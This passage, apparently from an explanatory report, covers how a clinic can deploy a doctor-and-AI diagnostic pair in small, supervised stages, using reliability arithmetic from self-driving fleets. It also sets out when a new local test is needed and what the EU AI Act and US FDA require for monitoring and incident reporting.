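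As in the conservative methods described earlier, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which any fault in the vehicle causes accidents too rarely to have been noticed so far but often enough to matter later. With a fixed fleet, two months of safe operation support operating for another ten months.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the maker adds vehicles at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the past driving takes only √6 ≈ 2.45 times as long. One safe year then supports only another 1.45 years. If the maker instead quadruples production after five years, the supported period ahead falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and does not recover until year eight.

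Most of the assessor's confidence still has to come from sources other than the vehicles' past driving. She needs initial confidence of 82% to justify as much driving again as the vehicles have already done, and about 95% to justify a hundred times as much, which is nearly all the confidence she is trying to reach. The method also requires that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident wipes out the confidence gained through the method.

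The clinic can't use these numbers for its pair's ordinary errors, but it can apply the principle of keeping each stage small enough that a failure would be tolerable. If the pair errs on 15% of capsule recordings when the clinic expected 5%, a first stage of 200 recordings would contain about 20 more wrong answers than expected, and a first stage of 2,000 would contain about 200 more.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, objects that building confidence in this way puts other road users at undue risk while the company finds out whether its vehicle is safe. The post rejects arguments that a system is "probably perfect", the kind of belief that Bishop and colleagues start from, and makes the same complaint about phased releases of updates. It suggests extending the safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, instead of just accumulating test miles.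 The accompanying slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), are especially critical of "safety testing" without a driver.

The objection is persuasive when nobody is there to catch an error. It is weaker for the clinic, which can have a specialist read every recording in the first stage before a patient receives an answer. The patients then bear little extra risk, and the specialist's readings provide labels. The clinic should withdraw the specialist only when it has enough of those labels, because after that its patients, like the other road users, will have nobody to catch an error.

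### Changes that call for a new local test

Not every change justifies repeating the whole test, but the clinic should decide beforehand which ones do. It should run a new local test of the doctors and AI together when:

- the supplier changes the model or the threshold, and a rerun on old cases shows new errors
- the clinic changes the protocol, such as who answers first or how the AI displays its advice
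- a new camera or a new group of patients produces images unlike those in the test
- doctors start to use the pair for a different question
- many of the doctors who took the test have left, or new ones defer to the AI very differently
- one member has overtaken the other
- the monitoring score sounds the alarm and nobody can find a cause that the clinic can reverse

If an update leaves the AI's answers on the old cases almost unchanged, a smaller test may be enough. The clinic can keep using the old version until the new one passes, if the supplier allows it.

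### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Organisations that use such a system will have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment.

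Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since the 27th had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices. Medical device manufacturers must already monitor their devices after sale under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

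In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. The agency's quality rules for manufacturers, in force since 2 February 2026, also cover complaints and corrective action. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to get a plan for future changes authorised in advance, and updates that follow the plan need no new application.

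Neither body of law requires a clinic to measure the joint error rate of its doctors and AI, or to check whether they still do better together than either would alone. An update can also be lawful even if nobody has retested the doctors and AI together. The clinic's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce each update early enough for the clinic to rerun the old cases.
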